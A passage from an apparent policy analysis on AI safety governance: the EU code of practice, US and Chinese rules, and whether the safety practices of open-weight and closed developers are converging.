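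The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories to the EU's code of practice included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and none of the large Chinese developers was on the list. Signing did not divide open from closed companies, and it doesn't predict their grades well, since Mistral and xAI both signed the safety chapter and scored below Meta.

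Safety practices differ partly because the rules leave developers a lot of freedom. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* argues that developers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risk and what they tell the EU's AI Office. Developers' methods, baselines and reporting formats differ so much that their results are hard to compare. The report also criticises the limited attention to trusted access programmes, in which approved users get a model with fewer restrictions. This criticism applies mainly to closed developers.

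#### The United States

President Trump revoked the Biden administration's reporting requirements for advanced AI in January 2025. That summer, Özcan and colleagues found that no enforceable federal framework specifically addressed open-weight models. At the state level, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to report safety incidents and publish safety frameworks, and neither law exempts open-weight models.

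In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary framework that would let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release. It is unclear how the framework treats open-weight models. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about the framework.

Early access would be most useful for open-weight models, because developers can't recall them after release. But a voluntary American arrangement has little influence over Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Hall interviewed, therefore doubts that restricting American developers would keep capable models from malicious users. His argument is strongest against measures that apply only in the United States, and weaker against safety tests that the United States and China might both agree to require.

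#### China

China's main rules on generative AI, from 2023, apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues note that the rules focus more on content, intellectual property and users' rights than on tests for unexpected abilities. Under a supporting technical standard from 2024, developers should keep at least 2,000 test questions, and a model should refuse at least 95% of those it ought to refuse. Many of the questions concern political and other forbidden content.

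A Chinese developer can therefore test its model extensively for the authorities without learning, or telling the public, whether the model could help with a biological weapon. Alibaba treats its open and closed models similarly, which fits an explanation based on these testing requirements better than one based on openness. The requirements may also explain why some Chinese models reliably refuse political questions but comply with requests to write exploits.

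Chinese policy has begun to cover larger risks, including the misuse of open-source models and the loss of human control over AI. The government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework listed both as concerns in version 2.0, from September 2025. The framework, now at version 3.0, is guidance and carries no penalties of its own, but Chinese developers could expect binding rules on these subjects to follow and might prefer to act first.

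### Whether the two groups are converging

The safety norms of open-weight and closed developers may be converging. In the second half of 2026, several open-weight developers took steps that had been more typical of closed ones. Z.ai delayed a release for safety reasons, Moonshot cut hacking material from its training data, DeepSeek wrote down conditions for publishing weights, and Thinking Machines proposed releasing models in stages. Closed developers moved partly in the other direction, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind weakened earlier pledges to pause.

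Written policies are easy to copy, so the sacrifices companies make to follow them are a better sign of convergence. So far these sacrifices have been modest. Z.ai gave up two weeks, and Moonshot gave up a small part of its model's hacking ability. DeepSeek has not yet announced that it withheld a model under its new rules. OpenAI, by contrast, keeps restricting its most capable products, but it loses less by doing so because it sells hosted access.

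Rising capability best explains the timing and subject of these changes. Z.ai's delay and Moonshot's data cuts both concerned hacking, where models had just become much more dangerous. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" in the same field during the same few months. If this explanation is right, open-weight developers will probably take similar steps on biological risk as their models become more capable in biology, even without new laws.

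Regulation has had some influence too. The EU code names four systemic risks that signatories must assess, and DeepSeek's policy covers the same four. The influence may have been indirect, because DeepSeek took its red lines from Concordia AI's Framework 2.0, which also uses those four risks. Moonshot's cuts came a week after China proposed controls on exports of hacking tools. Retraining a model takes longer than a week, so unless Moonshot knew of the plan beforehand, the proposal more likely affected what it announced than its original decision to filter.

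Developers also have reputations to protect. American and British government institutes publish tests of Chinese open-weight models within weeks of their release, and companies choosing a model can read the results. To use this pressure, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* proposes a minimum standard consisting only of defences that at least one developer already uses in its products, so a company that falls short can't easily call the standard impossible. A standard based on hosted products would work for open-weight developers only where the defence is part of the model, so they would need an equivalent for weights, such as a required fine-tuning test.

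The three explanations can all be true of the same company, but they imply different things about how long the changes will last. Precautions that depend on reputation could weaken when public attention shifts, and those that depend on how a developer compares with its rivals could weaken whenever a rival releases a stronger model. A legal duty to test before release would still apply in both cases, if it covered the countries where the leading open-weight developers work.
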